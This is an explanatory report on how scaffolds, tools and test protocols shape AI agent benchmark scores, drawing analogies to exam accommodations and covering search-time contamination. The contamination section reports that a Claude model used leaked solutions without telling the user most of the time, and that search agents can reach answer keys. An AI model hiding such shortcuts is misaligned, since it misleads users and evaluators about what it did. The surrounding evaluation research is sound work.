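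They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair the agents' poor scientific reasoning. Comparing two similar scaffolds would be weak evidence for that, but they also tried a much stronger aid by starting the agent partway through a successful earlier attempt. One or two steps from that attempt were enough to help with routine workflows. In three harder domains, such as identifying unknown ions, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

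At the other extreme, little or none of a score may be due to the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The agent's task was to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, but the original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

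In a follow-up on one task, seven models submitted identical data through that scaffold. When the models had to do the work themselves, four got a perfect average accuracy score over five runs and two got zero. Anyone who saw only the original leaderboard might have concluded that the models were equally able.

A factor can contribute to a score even if its share of the variance is zero. In that benchmark, the model made no difference because the scaffold did the important parts of the task. In others, every scaffold gives the model a command line, so the command line explains none of the variance, yet Brilliantov and colleagues found that access to one mattered more than any search strategy they tried. Variance shares explain why scores differ within a group of systems, but they can't be used to divide the credit for one system's success.

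### Ability and difficulty

Percentage points are an awkward unit for these comparisons. A scaffold can add ten points to a score of 50% but not to one of 95%. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, avoids this by giving each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Bulut's version splits the ability of an AI agent into three parts:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *m* + *s* + *d* − *b*

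Here *p* is the chance that the agent solves a task, *m* is the model's ability, *s* is the scaffold's, *d* is an adjustment for the particular pairing, and *b* is the task's difficulty. The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 when the chance is 50%. Suppose *m* is 1.5, *s* is 0.5, *d* is −0.2 and *b* is 0.8. The right side is then 1, which gives a 73% chance of success. A scaffold that is better by one unit would raise a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

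Bulut fitted this statistical model to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. Across all the runs, 53% of the variance in ability was associated with the AI model, 38% with the scaffold and 9% with the particular pairing of the two. Bulut distrusts this split because 93 of the 111 AI models appeared in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold have only run together, their separate effects can't be estimated from the scores alone, so the statistical method divides the variance between them largely by assumption.

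The model's 81% share comes from a smaller group of 35 runs, in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In those runs, the scaffold's share was 14% and the pairing's was 5%. These estimates are very uncertain because the group had only ten models and ten scaffolds. The intervals run from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the scaffold. The estimates are more precise for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, because more of its models appeared in several scaffolds. Over 143 runs, the shares were 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for the pairing, and the scaffold's interval was 4% to 14%.

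These leaderboards include systems of very unequal ability. The SWE-bench runs date from 2023 to 2026 and solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks. The weak early models raise the share attributed to the model, as the hypothetical fourth model does in the grid. The Terminal-Bench runs cover only about seven months, so years of progress can't explain the 88%. But the 55 models differ in size and price, so their performance would still vary a great deal.

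Scaffolds can have a large effect even when their share is small. In the SWE-bench group of 35 runs, the standard deviation of scaffold ability was about 0.92 units. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to 72%. On Terminal-Bench, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise it from 50% to about 62%.

Knowing the scaffold was less useful for prediction. Bulut predicted scores for model-scaffold pairings left out of the fitted data, which still included each model and each scaffold in other pairings. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Averaging the same model's other runs did about as well, with an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the scaffold as well as the model reduced the error slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.1.

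### Do the two abilities simply add up?

If *d* is always zero, a good scaffold helps every model by the same number of units, and scaffolds rank in the same order for every model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) made this assumption in *Agent Psychometrics*. They predicted which SWE-bench Verified tasks unseen pairings of model and scaffold would solve, and scored 0.930 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every success ranked above every failure. A statistical model fitted to all the data, including the outcomes being predicted, scored 0.949.

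This is weaker support than it seems for the idea that model and scaffold effects simply add. Predictions based only on how often other agents had solved each task already scored 0.852. Bulut similarly found that most of the success in predicting results on single tasks comes from knowing which tasks are hard, which is not evidence of how models and scaffolds combine.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found evidence on the same leaderboard that the effects of model and scaffold don't simply add up. They measured the gap between two scaffolds with each of two models, and in six of nine tests the gap differed significantly between the models. For example, with GPT-4o, an agent from the company EPAM solved about 26% of tasks and a scaffold called Agentless solved 38% or 39%, but EPAM's agent did better than Agentless when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

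That reversal, however, depends on which of EPAM's submissions are counted. The size of the interaction implies that EPAM's agent led by only two or three points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score with that model is the average of three submissions, which solved 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8% of the tasks. If only the lowest were counted, EPAM's agent would have trailed Agentless with both models. Liu and colleagues' significance tests account for the choice of tasks, but not for this variation between submissions.

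Bulut's analysis mostly reconciles the two papers. Leaving out *d* makes the fit significantly worse on both benchmarks, so Liu and colleagues are right that the abilities don't strictly add up. But the pairing accounts for only 4% or 5% of the variance in ability where models and scaffolds overlap, so Ge and colleagues' assumption is a good approximation for most purposes. It can still be far off for a particular pairing. In the SWE-bench group, a pairing one standard deviation better than expected would solve a middling task 64% of the time instead of 50%.

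Some of that 4% or 5% isn't a real interaction. Two runs with the same labels may have used different versions of a scaffold or different limits on attempts, and *d* includes the effects of those differences and of chance. Data errors can also inflate that share. Bulut removed two runs whose published result files wrongly marked all or most tasks as failures. Keeping them would have raised the variance of the pairing more than fivefold.

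Bulut estimated each model's ability on Terminal-Bench from runs outside the benchmark's reference scaffold, and the estimates correlated 0.95 with how well the same models did inside it. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that performance belongs to the pairing of model and scaffold. Every score does come from a pairing, but if neither part had an ability that carried over to other pairings, the pairing share, *d*, would dominate, and it is small.

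Ge and colleagues warn that the abilities of models and scaffolds may no longer add together as companies train models with specialised scaffolds. Some of Kim and colleagues' models did far worse once their tools had new names, which shows how this could happen.

### A 28-point swing and two ties

The same strong model can score very differently in different scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another has separate planner, actor and rater roles. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold.

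That 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software error that mostly hit the more structured scaffolds. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap was 14 points. The gap reflects the scaffolds' tools as well as their structure, because ReAct had an interactive web browser while the other two had web search and a text editor. All the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so a scaffold with a planning step may have supplied planning that Opus would normally do for itself.

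Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier level, excluding the faulty runs, the gap shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus depended on the scaffold at least as much as the smaller models, though GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. A scaffold can add little on tasks that a model can nearly always do, which may explain the difference between the levels.

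METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found no such gain when it tested two popular commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Critics had suggested that Claude Code and Codex, which the companies optimise for their own models, would give much longer time horizons than the scaffolds METR normally uses. Those are ReAct and Triframe, and in Triframe several copies of the model propose and rate each action.

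In February 2026, METR compared the scaffolds Claude Code and ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex and Triframe for GPT-5. It repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, an almost even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Scaffolds may still matter despite this result. METR compared two commercial scaffolds with two general ones, all well made, and preliminary tests had suggested that ReAct worked better for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. Codex and Claude Code are also designed for a user who checks in occasionally, but METR's tasks had no user, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering to do more if the user wanted. Starace's gap and METR's near-ties are compatible if scaffolds differ a lot overall but good ones perform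 similarly on many tasks.

### When nothing changes but the score

Part of any gap between two scores is due to chance. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, web pages change, and a tool may time out in one run but not in the next. Ideally, a tester would run the same model in the same scaffold several times and compare the gap with the spread of scores across those runs.

Few leaderboards make this possible. Liu and colleagues found only five pairings on SWE-bench Verified with more than one submission under the same model and scaffold names. Scores within a pairing differed by a median of 5.4 points, and by 23.2 for EPAM's agent. These submissions were made on different dates, so changes to the scaffold probably explain some of the difference. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran each cell of their grid twice without deliberately changing anything, the two scores differed by no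 more than one point.

When Liu and colleagues had scores for a model in several scaffolds, its best and worst scores typically differed by 15.6 points. That is nearly three times the median for repeats, but the comparison exaggerates the scaffold's effect because a range tends to grow with the number of scores in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the widest range at 29.8 points, appeared in nine scaffolds.

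Small tests are noisier still. In their audit of tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that changing only the scaffold shifted one model's score by up to 0.267. Each score came from a single run of 15 tasks, so the shift amounts to four tasks. A difference of two tasks separates a score of 0.733 from one of 0.867. If a system had an independent 80% chance of solving each task, its results on two runs of the same 15 tasks would differ by at least two tasks about half the time.

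In that audit, the scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%. The scaffold's share was larger, as in the three-by-three grid, but none of the differences between scaffolds was statistically significant. The auditors describe the noise as about as large as the spread they measured, so even the order of the two shares might change if the audit were rerun.

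## What do exam rules on calculators, open books and accommodations teach about tools?

Variance shares describe how much a tool or scaffold changes scores, but not which tools a tester should allow. Examiners have long faced the same choice with human candidates. They usually decide what the exam should measure, then forbid aids that would do that part of the work. An exam board can allow a calculator without deciding whether the ability belongs to the candidate alone or to the candidate and calculator together.

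### What a test should measure

In psychology, a test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. Anything else that systematically raises or lowers scores adds construct-irrelevant variance. For example, if a physics exam uses long, difficult sentences, two candidates who know the same physics may get different marks because one reads better.

The psychologist Samuel Messick set out this idea in a 1989 handbook chapter and distinguished two forms of it. Irrelevant difficulty lowers the scores of people who have the ability, as the long sentences do, while irrelevant easiness raises the scores of people who lack it, as when a question's wording gives away the answer. A test can also measure too little, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. For example, a driving test in an empty car park leaves out traffic. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the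 main American guide for test makers, uses the same terms.

Some aids only remove irrelevant difficulty, as glasses do in a history exam. The National Council on Measurement in Education calls this kind of change an accommodation if the score keeps its meaning and a modification if it doesn't. *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, a briefing from the American Educational Research Association, adds that scores from a modified test may not be comparable with ordinary ones.

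The same aid can be an accommodation in one test and a modification in another. According to NAGB, the board that sets policy for the main US national school assessment, extra time may be appropriate in a reading test if the construct doesn't include reading speed. Reading the test aloud probably changes the construct, so NAGB advises against combining those scores with ordinary ones. In a mathematics test, reading the questions aloud would usually not change the construct.

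### Calculators and open books

The College Board first allowed calculators on the SAT, an American college admissions test, in 1994. In 2016 it split the mathematics into 20 questions without a calculator and 38 with one. The digital version that American students have taken since 2024 allows a calculator throughout and has a graphing calculator built in. Each rule suits a test of different skills. The 2016 test partly measured calculation by hand. Students taking the current one can leave most of the calculation to the software, but they still have to decide what to calculate.

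Other exams measure performance both with and without a calculator. The US national assessment allows calculators for only some blocks of mathematics questions. In England, the GCSE mathematics exam, which pupils take at about 16, has one paper without a calculator and two with. The final grade combines the marks from all three, so it doesn't show how well a pupil did under each condition.

Critics of calculators worried that pupils would lose the skills the machine replaced. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons mostly kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade. Aimee Ellington's 2003 analysis of 54 studies found improvements when pupils had calculators in both lessons and tests. These reviews could address the worry only because some of the studies tested pupils without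 calculators, since a score earned with a calculator is weak evidence of what a pupil can do without one.

Open books raise the same issue for memory. In a 2008 experiment by Pooja Agarwal and colleagues, students scored higher on an open-book test than on a closed-book one, but when tested without the book a week later, they remembered about equally well after either format. Steven Durning and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2015 and found too little evidence to recommend using only one format. The questions largely determine what an open-book exam tests. "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" tests whether a student can use an index, while a question about why a particular distillation failed may still test their understanding of chemistry.

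### Who gains from an accommodation?

Examiners can partly check whether an aid is fair by looking at who benefits. National Academies' *Keeping Score for All* (2004), a review of US testing policy, discusses a standard called the interaction hypothesis. It holds that a valid accommodation helps the candidates who need it and leaves everyone else's scores unchanged. If *G*ᵈ is the average gain among candidates with a disability and *G*ⁿ the average gain among the others, the hypothesis requires

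*G*ᵈ > 0 and *G*ⁿ = 0.

Large print should easily qualify as a fair accommodation, because people with good eyesight gain nothing from it. In an experiment with Texas third-graders, testers read proper nouns and the openings of questions aloud and spread the reading test over two sessions. Only the pupils with dyslexia benefited, and their odds of passing rose sevenfold.

Stephen Sireci, Stanley Scarpati and Shuhong Li reviewed the research on extra time in 2005 and found that it tended to help students with and without disabilities, but helped those with disabilities more. An earlier report, *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, had found the same pattern for extra time, but no consistent result across accommodations in general, because the aids and the students varied so much. Both reviews proposed revising the hypothesis. Under the weaker standard, which researchers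 call differential boost, *G*ᵈ only has to be larger than *G*ⁿ.

Suppose extra time raises the average from 50 to 62 among candidates with dyslexia and from 70 to 74 among the rest. The accommodation fails the interaction hypothesis but passes the weaker standard. The four-point gain suggests that the time limit lowered the scores of candidates without dyslexia too. If speed isn't part of the construct, it may be better to give everyone more time.

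Differential boost alone can't establish that an accommodation is fair. If every pupil gets a calculator in an arithmetic test, the weakest pupils will probably gain the most, since they had the most marks to gain. The calculator would then look like a fair accommodation even though the test no longer measured arithmetic. Someone still has to decide what the test is meant to measure, and NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025) criticizes people who grant accommodations for often focusing on other things. It describes many accommodations as "comfort measures".

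### Is walking part of golf?

The U.S. Supreme Court's *PGA TOUR, Inc. v. Casey Martin* (2001) concerned a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder that made walking a full course painful and dangerous. He wanted to ride in a cart, but the PGA Tour required players to walk. U.S. disability law requires "reasonable modifications" unless they would "fundamentally alter the nature" of what is offered. These modifications include what test makers would call accommodations.

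The Court described two ways a change could fundamentally alter a tournament. It might change an essential part of golf, as doubling the diameter of the hole would, even if it affected all players equally. Or it might change something minor but give one player an advantage over the rest. The Court decided, by seven votes to two, that the cart did neither. The essence of golf was making shots, and the Tour allowed carts in its senior events and early qualifying rounds.

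The Tour argued that walking mattered because it tired the players. An expert calculated that walking the course used about 500 calories over five hours, and the trial judge found that this fatigue wasn't normally significant. Even with a cart, Martin had to walk about a quarter of the course, and the judge found that he got more tired than his rivals who walked all of it. Another federal court had reached the opposite conclusion about a different golfer, reasoning that walking tested stamina, which was part of the competition.

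Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He argued that calling a rule essential means that it is necessary for some purpose, and a game has no purpose except amusement. He concluded that all its rules are arbitrary and that a court can't overrule the organisers about which ones matter. *The Dilemma of Ignorance*, a law article on the case, similarly objects that the Court had to judge the nature of professional golf with little information.

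Scalia's argument is much weaker when applied to exams and benchmarks, because they do have a purpose. Colleges use admissions tests to predict who will cope with their courses, and people use benchmarks to judge what a model can do, so it makes sense to ask whether a tool would defeat that purpose. Allowing a calculator in an arithmetic benchmark is like making the golf hole bigger, since it changes what the test measures even if every model gets one. Giving a search engine to only one of two models is like giving a cart to a golfer who doesn't need it.

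### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%.

AI companies now often report scores both with and without tools. In September 2026, Anthropic published both for three generations of its models. On the exam, the tools let models search the web, open web pages and run code. The table also includes Chartography, 100 tasks about reading unusual charts. For those tasks, the tools were a computer with the image file on it and a way to crop the image.

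| Model | Last Exam, no tools | Last Exam, tools | Chartography, no tools | Chartography, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 42.6% | 86.2% |

Whether the chart tools are an accommodation depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how well a model reads a chart by looking at it, software that can measure the image changes the skill being tested. If it is meant to measure whether a user will get the right number from a chart, withholding the tools adds irrelevant difficulty.

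On both tests, the models that did worse without tools gained more from them. Opus 5 gained 53.4 points on Chartography and Fable 5.1 gained 43.6, which cut the gap between them from 13 points to about three. This is differential boost, but it doesn't show that the test measures the same ability with tools as without them. The tools removed about three-quarters of each model's errors, so Opus 5 gained more because it had made more errors without them.

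Allowing tools can even reverse a small gap between two models. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the companies' own documents, Claude Mythos 5 scored higher than the older Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam without tools (59.0% to 56.8%) but slightly lower with them (64.5% to 64.7%). The 0.2-point difference is too small to mean much. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 10.8 points, from 41.4% to 52.2%, about twice Mythos 5's gain.

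Leaderboards often fail to make these distinctions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that the official leaderboard covers models without tools, and that other lists mix scores on the whole exam with those on its text-only part. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 70.0%, a figure from Moonshot's own launch table in October 2026. The listing records neither the scaffold nor who ran the test, so the five-point lead over Fable 5.1 could partly reflect a better search tool, or a tool with access to pages that Anthropic blocked.

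### Research, or finding the answer key?

*Humanity's Last Exam* states that its questions "cannot be quickly answered via internet retrieval", in a description reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. For such questions, giving a model a search tool would mostly test its research skills: deciding what to look for, judging sources and combining what they contain. But the exam has been released publicly, and pages that discuss its questions may now contain the answers. A model that finds one of those pages is like a candidate in an open-book exam whose book includes the marking scheme. Finding the answers this way is an example of what Messick meant by irrelevant easiness.

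Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens with medical questions. They distinguished three kinds of leak:

- The search results include sites that host benchmarks or exam questions.
- A page the agent opens contains the question's text or its specific context, but not the answer.
- A page contains both the question and its answer.

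The main agent tested, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored higher with web search on all six benchmarks. On MedMCQA, an older set of questions from medical entrance exams, its score rose from 72.5% to 87.3%. It found leaked answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions, nearly a quarter, and got over 95% of those right. If those questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, leaked answers would explain roughly six of the 15 points gained.

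Leaked answers explain much less of the improvement from search on newer benchmarks. On 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, search raised the agent's score from 15.4% to 24.8%, which is 14 more correct answers. The detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions. It can miss some, since it found 83.3% of the cases that people had identified in another benchmark, but most of the improvement probably came from something other than leaked answers.

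Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to four percentage points. That figure matches the gap between the agent's scores on all 149 questions and on those where the search returned no benchmark sites. The comparison is valid only if both groups of questions are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions where no benchmark site appeared, perhaps because it searched more when a question was difficult.

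The middle kind of leak is the hardest to judge. Wang and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent finds the article a question was based on, but finding the right article is much of what a doctor does when researching an unusual case. It is a shortcut on a test of reasoning from general medical knowledge, but part of the skill on a test of research.

One way to separate the two is to block the suspect pages and compare scores. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the questions. Another Claude model then reads the transcripts, and Anthropic marks as wrong any answer confirmed to come from such a source. The correction can be tiny, as when a better detector found three more cases for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic (2026) lowered its score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

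Testers can't rely on models to report leaks. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, such as in an earlier version that someone had reverted. The model used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

New questions are a stronger check, because no page can yet contain their answers. They also help when a model is tested without tools, since it may still have learned the answers in training. ArXivMath, for example, takes its problems from new research papers each month. On the June 2026 problems, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them, but its training data ran up to June, and Anthropic couldn't rule out an overlap.

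Search can also add little because the model already knows the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents are searching or only verifying what they already know. If a model uses the web only to confirm what it knows, its score with search is poor evidence of research skill. Its score without search helps show how often this might be happening.

### No normal state without tools

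The comparison with exams fails in one important respect, because a model has no normal unaided state. A pupil who puts the calculator away still has a pencil and a few hours, and people do much of their thinking in similar conditions, so "unaided" has a fairly clear meaning for pupils. But even the simplest test of a model depends on the tester's choices.

"No tools" can therefore mean very different conditions. In Anthropic's runs of Humanity's Last Exam, a model without tools could still use up to a million tokens per question, the equivalent of far more scratch paper than any exam hall would provide. GPT-5's multiplication scores showed that the amount of written reasoning can matter a great deal even when calculators are forbidden. Some rankings give every model the same tools, which makes the conditions uniform but not necessarily normal.

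The interaction hypothesis also requires a group of candidates who face a barrier and a group who don't. Models rarely divide into two such groups. The closest case may be a text-only model given a chemistry question with a diagram. A written description of the diagram would be an accommodation if the question is meant to test only chemistry, and a modification if it is also meant to test reading diagrams. But Martin couldn't choose to have a healthy leg, whereas the developer could train the next version of the model to read images.

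Exam rules also serve purposes that have no counterpart in a model test. Martin had a legal right to compete, and a school may forbid calculators so that pupils practise long division. A model has no such right, and using a calculator doesn't make its weights worse at arithmetic. Without these purposes, the choice of which tools to allow depends on what the tester wants to learn from the score. A company choosing a research assistant should usually test it with the search tool it will have, while a scientist who wants to know what training put into the weights should switch search off.

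## What is a fair comparison between two models?

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both have the same tools, because the scaffold that runs those tools may suit one model better. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four scaffolds, with the same tool permissions and resource limits and four runs of every task. One of the benchmarks, ClawMark, has 100 tasks that imitate multi-day work and is scored from 0 to 100. The table compares Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on ClawMark under three protocols.

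| Protocol | Question it answers | Kimi K2.7 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed scaffold, Codex CLI | Which model does better in Codex CLI? | 12.0 | 61.2 |
| One fixed scaffold, OpenCode | Which model does better in OpenCode? | 70.4 | 63.6 |
| Each model in its best scaffold | Which model does better when set up well? | 70.4 | 63.6 |
| Full grid, averaged over four scaffolds | Which model does better across scaffolds? | 38.2 | 57.5 |

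A fourth protocol gives both models the same amount of money or tokens and compares how much each accomplishes. All four protocols are legitimate, but the question "which model is better?" doesn't specify which one to use.

### One scaffold for every model

The simplest way to compare models is to run them all in the same scaffold, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was built around this design. One of HAL's benchmarks, CORE-Bench, gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in HAL's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, nine points behind the older Opus 4.1.

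In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the maintainers of CORE-Bench that Opus 4.5 did far better in Anthropic's Claude Code. They checked, agreed, and published the scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
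| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.1 from first of the four models to last. The maintainers then corrected some grading errors, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. That correction was unrelated to the scaffold, so the scaffold's effect is the difference between 42% and 78%.

The maintainers weren't sure what caused the gap. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. For HAL, the maintainers had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, so one scaffold could serve all models, but they concluded that this might no longer hold. They began to consider using scaffolds that suit particular models, and called on AI companies to disclose the scaffold behind every published score.

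The main objection to a fixed scaffold is that it may favour one model. Running every model in Claude Code wouldn't remove the problem, since it might favour Anthropic's models over other companies'. A fixed scaffold is still the right choice for a business that has already built its software around one and only wants to know which model to put in it.

### Each model at its best

Harding and Sharadin reject the idea that identical conditions make a comparison fair. The same prompt can hold one model back more than another, so identical conditions standardise performance and not capability. They object to HELM, a well-known set of benchmarks, for giving every model the same prompts on the grounds that prompts are part of how users behave. In their view, that confuses what a model can do with what users can do with it. Their own procedure has four steps:

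1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and prepare many questions.
2. Run each model under several sets of conditions, including prompts tailored to that model.
3. Discard the outputs that weren't attempts at the task, using a test chosen in advance.
4. Compare the models' success rates, each under the conditions in which it does best.

The third step also stops a tester from rigging the conditions, for example with a prompt that contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin also suggest a shortcut for the second step. If a very small amount of extra training gets a model to do the task, that is indirect evidence that it already could.

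The procedure has no rule for when to stop looking for better conditions, so the best result found depends on how hard someone tried. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to get the most out of it and 62.2% with a lot. If one model gets a month of engineering and the other gets an afternoon, the comparison partly measures the difference in engineering effort.

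Published scores often reflect different levels of effort. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, on which six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 45.9%, and it scored 55.4% in Claude Code. Anyone who compared 55.4% with the other five models' standard scores would give Opus a lead of at least 9.5 points without having tried the others in scaffolds made for them.

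Trying many scaffolds also inflates the best score by chance. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks with each of ten scaffolds, the best of the ten scores would average about 61%. A tester can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another. Trying the same number of options for each model also makes the search fairer.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both score 100% on a corrected version of CORE-Bench when the best scaffold is picked separately for each task. Both models can therefore solve every task with some scaffold. But the score no longer distinguishes them, and a user couldn't reproduce it without knowing beforehand which scaffold would work for each task.

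When each model runs in its own company's scaffold, the comparison is between products. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, gave Codex and Claude Code the same web search access, budgets and prompts. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex did better than Claude Code with Opus 4.5. This result can help someone choose between the two products, but it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the model.

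### Every model in every scaffold

Testing every model in every scaffold shows whether one model's lead depends on the scaffold. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex CLI, but MiniMax M3 won by 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode. Someone who tested the models in only one of those scaffolds would not have seen that the order could change.

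A grid requires many runs, 52,168 in this study. The more basic objection is that its average includes pairings nobody would choose. Kimi averaged only 38.2 on ClawMark because it scored about 12 in two of the four scaffolds. Nearly all of those runs ended normally, so a check for crashes would have missed the problem. But a user who saw the scores would pick another scaffold. The average is most useful to someone who doesn't know which scaffold the model will run in.

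Most leaderboards have only part of a grid. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used HAL's partial grids, with 29,923 runs of 54 models on nine benchmarks, to estimate how far scaffolds agree about the ranking of models. Their measure works like a check on whether two examiners would rank the same students alike, with scaffolds in place of examiners. For a benchmark with *n* tasks, it is

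agreement = (*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *P* + *E*/*n*)

Here *M* is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, and *T* is the variance from different models being good at different tasks. *P* is the variance from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and *E* is the remaining noise. Agreement is close to 1 when *P* and *E* are small.

The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These numbers behave like correlations between the models' results in two scaffolds. If the models' abilities follow a bell curve, as the study assumes, an estimate of 0.852 means that whichever of two randomly chosen models is ahead in one scaffold would also be ahead in a second about 82% of the time. At 0.151, it would be ahead about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

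Someone reading an Online-Mind2Web leaderboard therefore learns little about which model would do better in their own scaffold. A CORE-Bench leaderboard is much more informative, but Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 switched order on that benchmark. An agreement of 0.852 across 34 models of very unequal ability doesn't guarantee that any particular pair will stay in the same order.

The estimates are also rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. Agreement isn't always low, though. In Bulut's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, models' results carried over well between scaffolds.

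Adding tasks barely helps, because *P* doesn't shrink as *n* grows. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks and CORE-Bench Hard has 45. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks models when results are averaged over its scaffolds. With infinitely many similar tasks, Online-Mind2Web's reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing in more scaffolds would reduce the effect of *P*. If the aim is a general ranking, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks also helps, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

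The same data rank complete systems very well, with reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994. Readers can therefore trust the order of a leaderboard that ranks each model together with its scaffold, but the same scores are much weaker evidence for a ranking of the models alone.

### The same budget

Two setups with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens per solved task. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. They divided all the tokens used, including those used in failed attempts, by the number of tasks solved.

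| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

When the model was held fixed, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and tokens per solved task differed by about forty-fold. With only 50 tasks, most of the differences in success could be due to chance, but the difference in tokens is far too large to be. OpenCode took only slightly more turns than Goose, so its higher token use came mainly from using more tokens per turn.

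The cost may not differ forty-fold, because the scaffolds counted tokens in different ways, and the totals for OpenCode and OpenHands included tokens reused from a cache, which providers usually sell at a discount. But other comparisons show large gaps in token use too. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights completed a software task with 17,416 tokens in one scaffold and 2,418,828 in another, 139 times as many.

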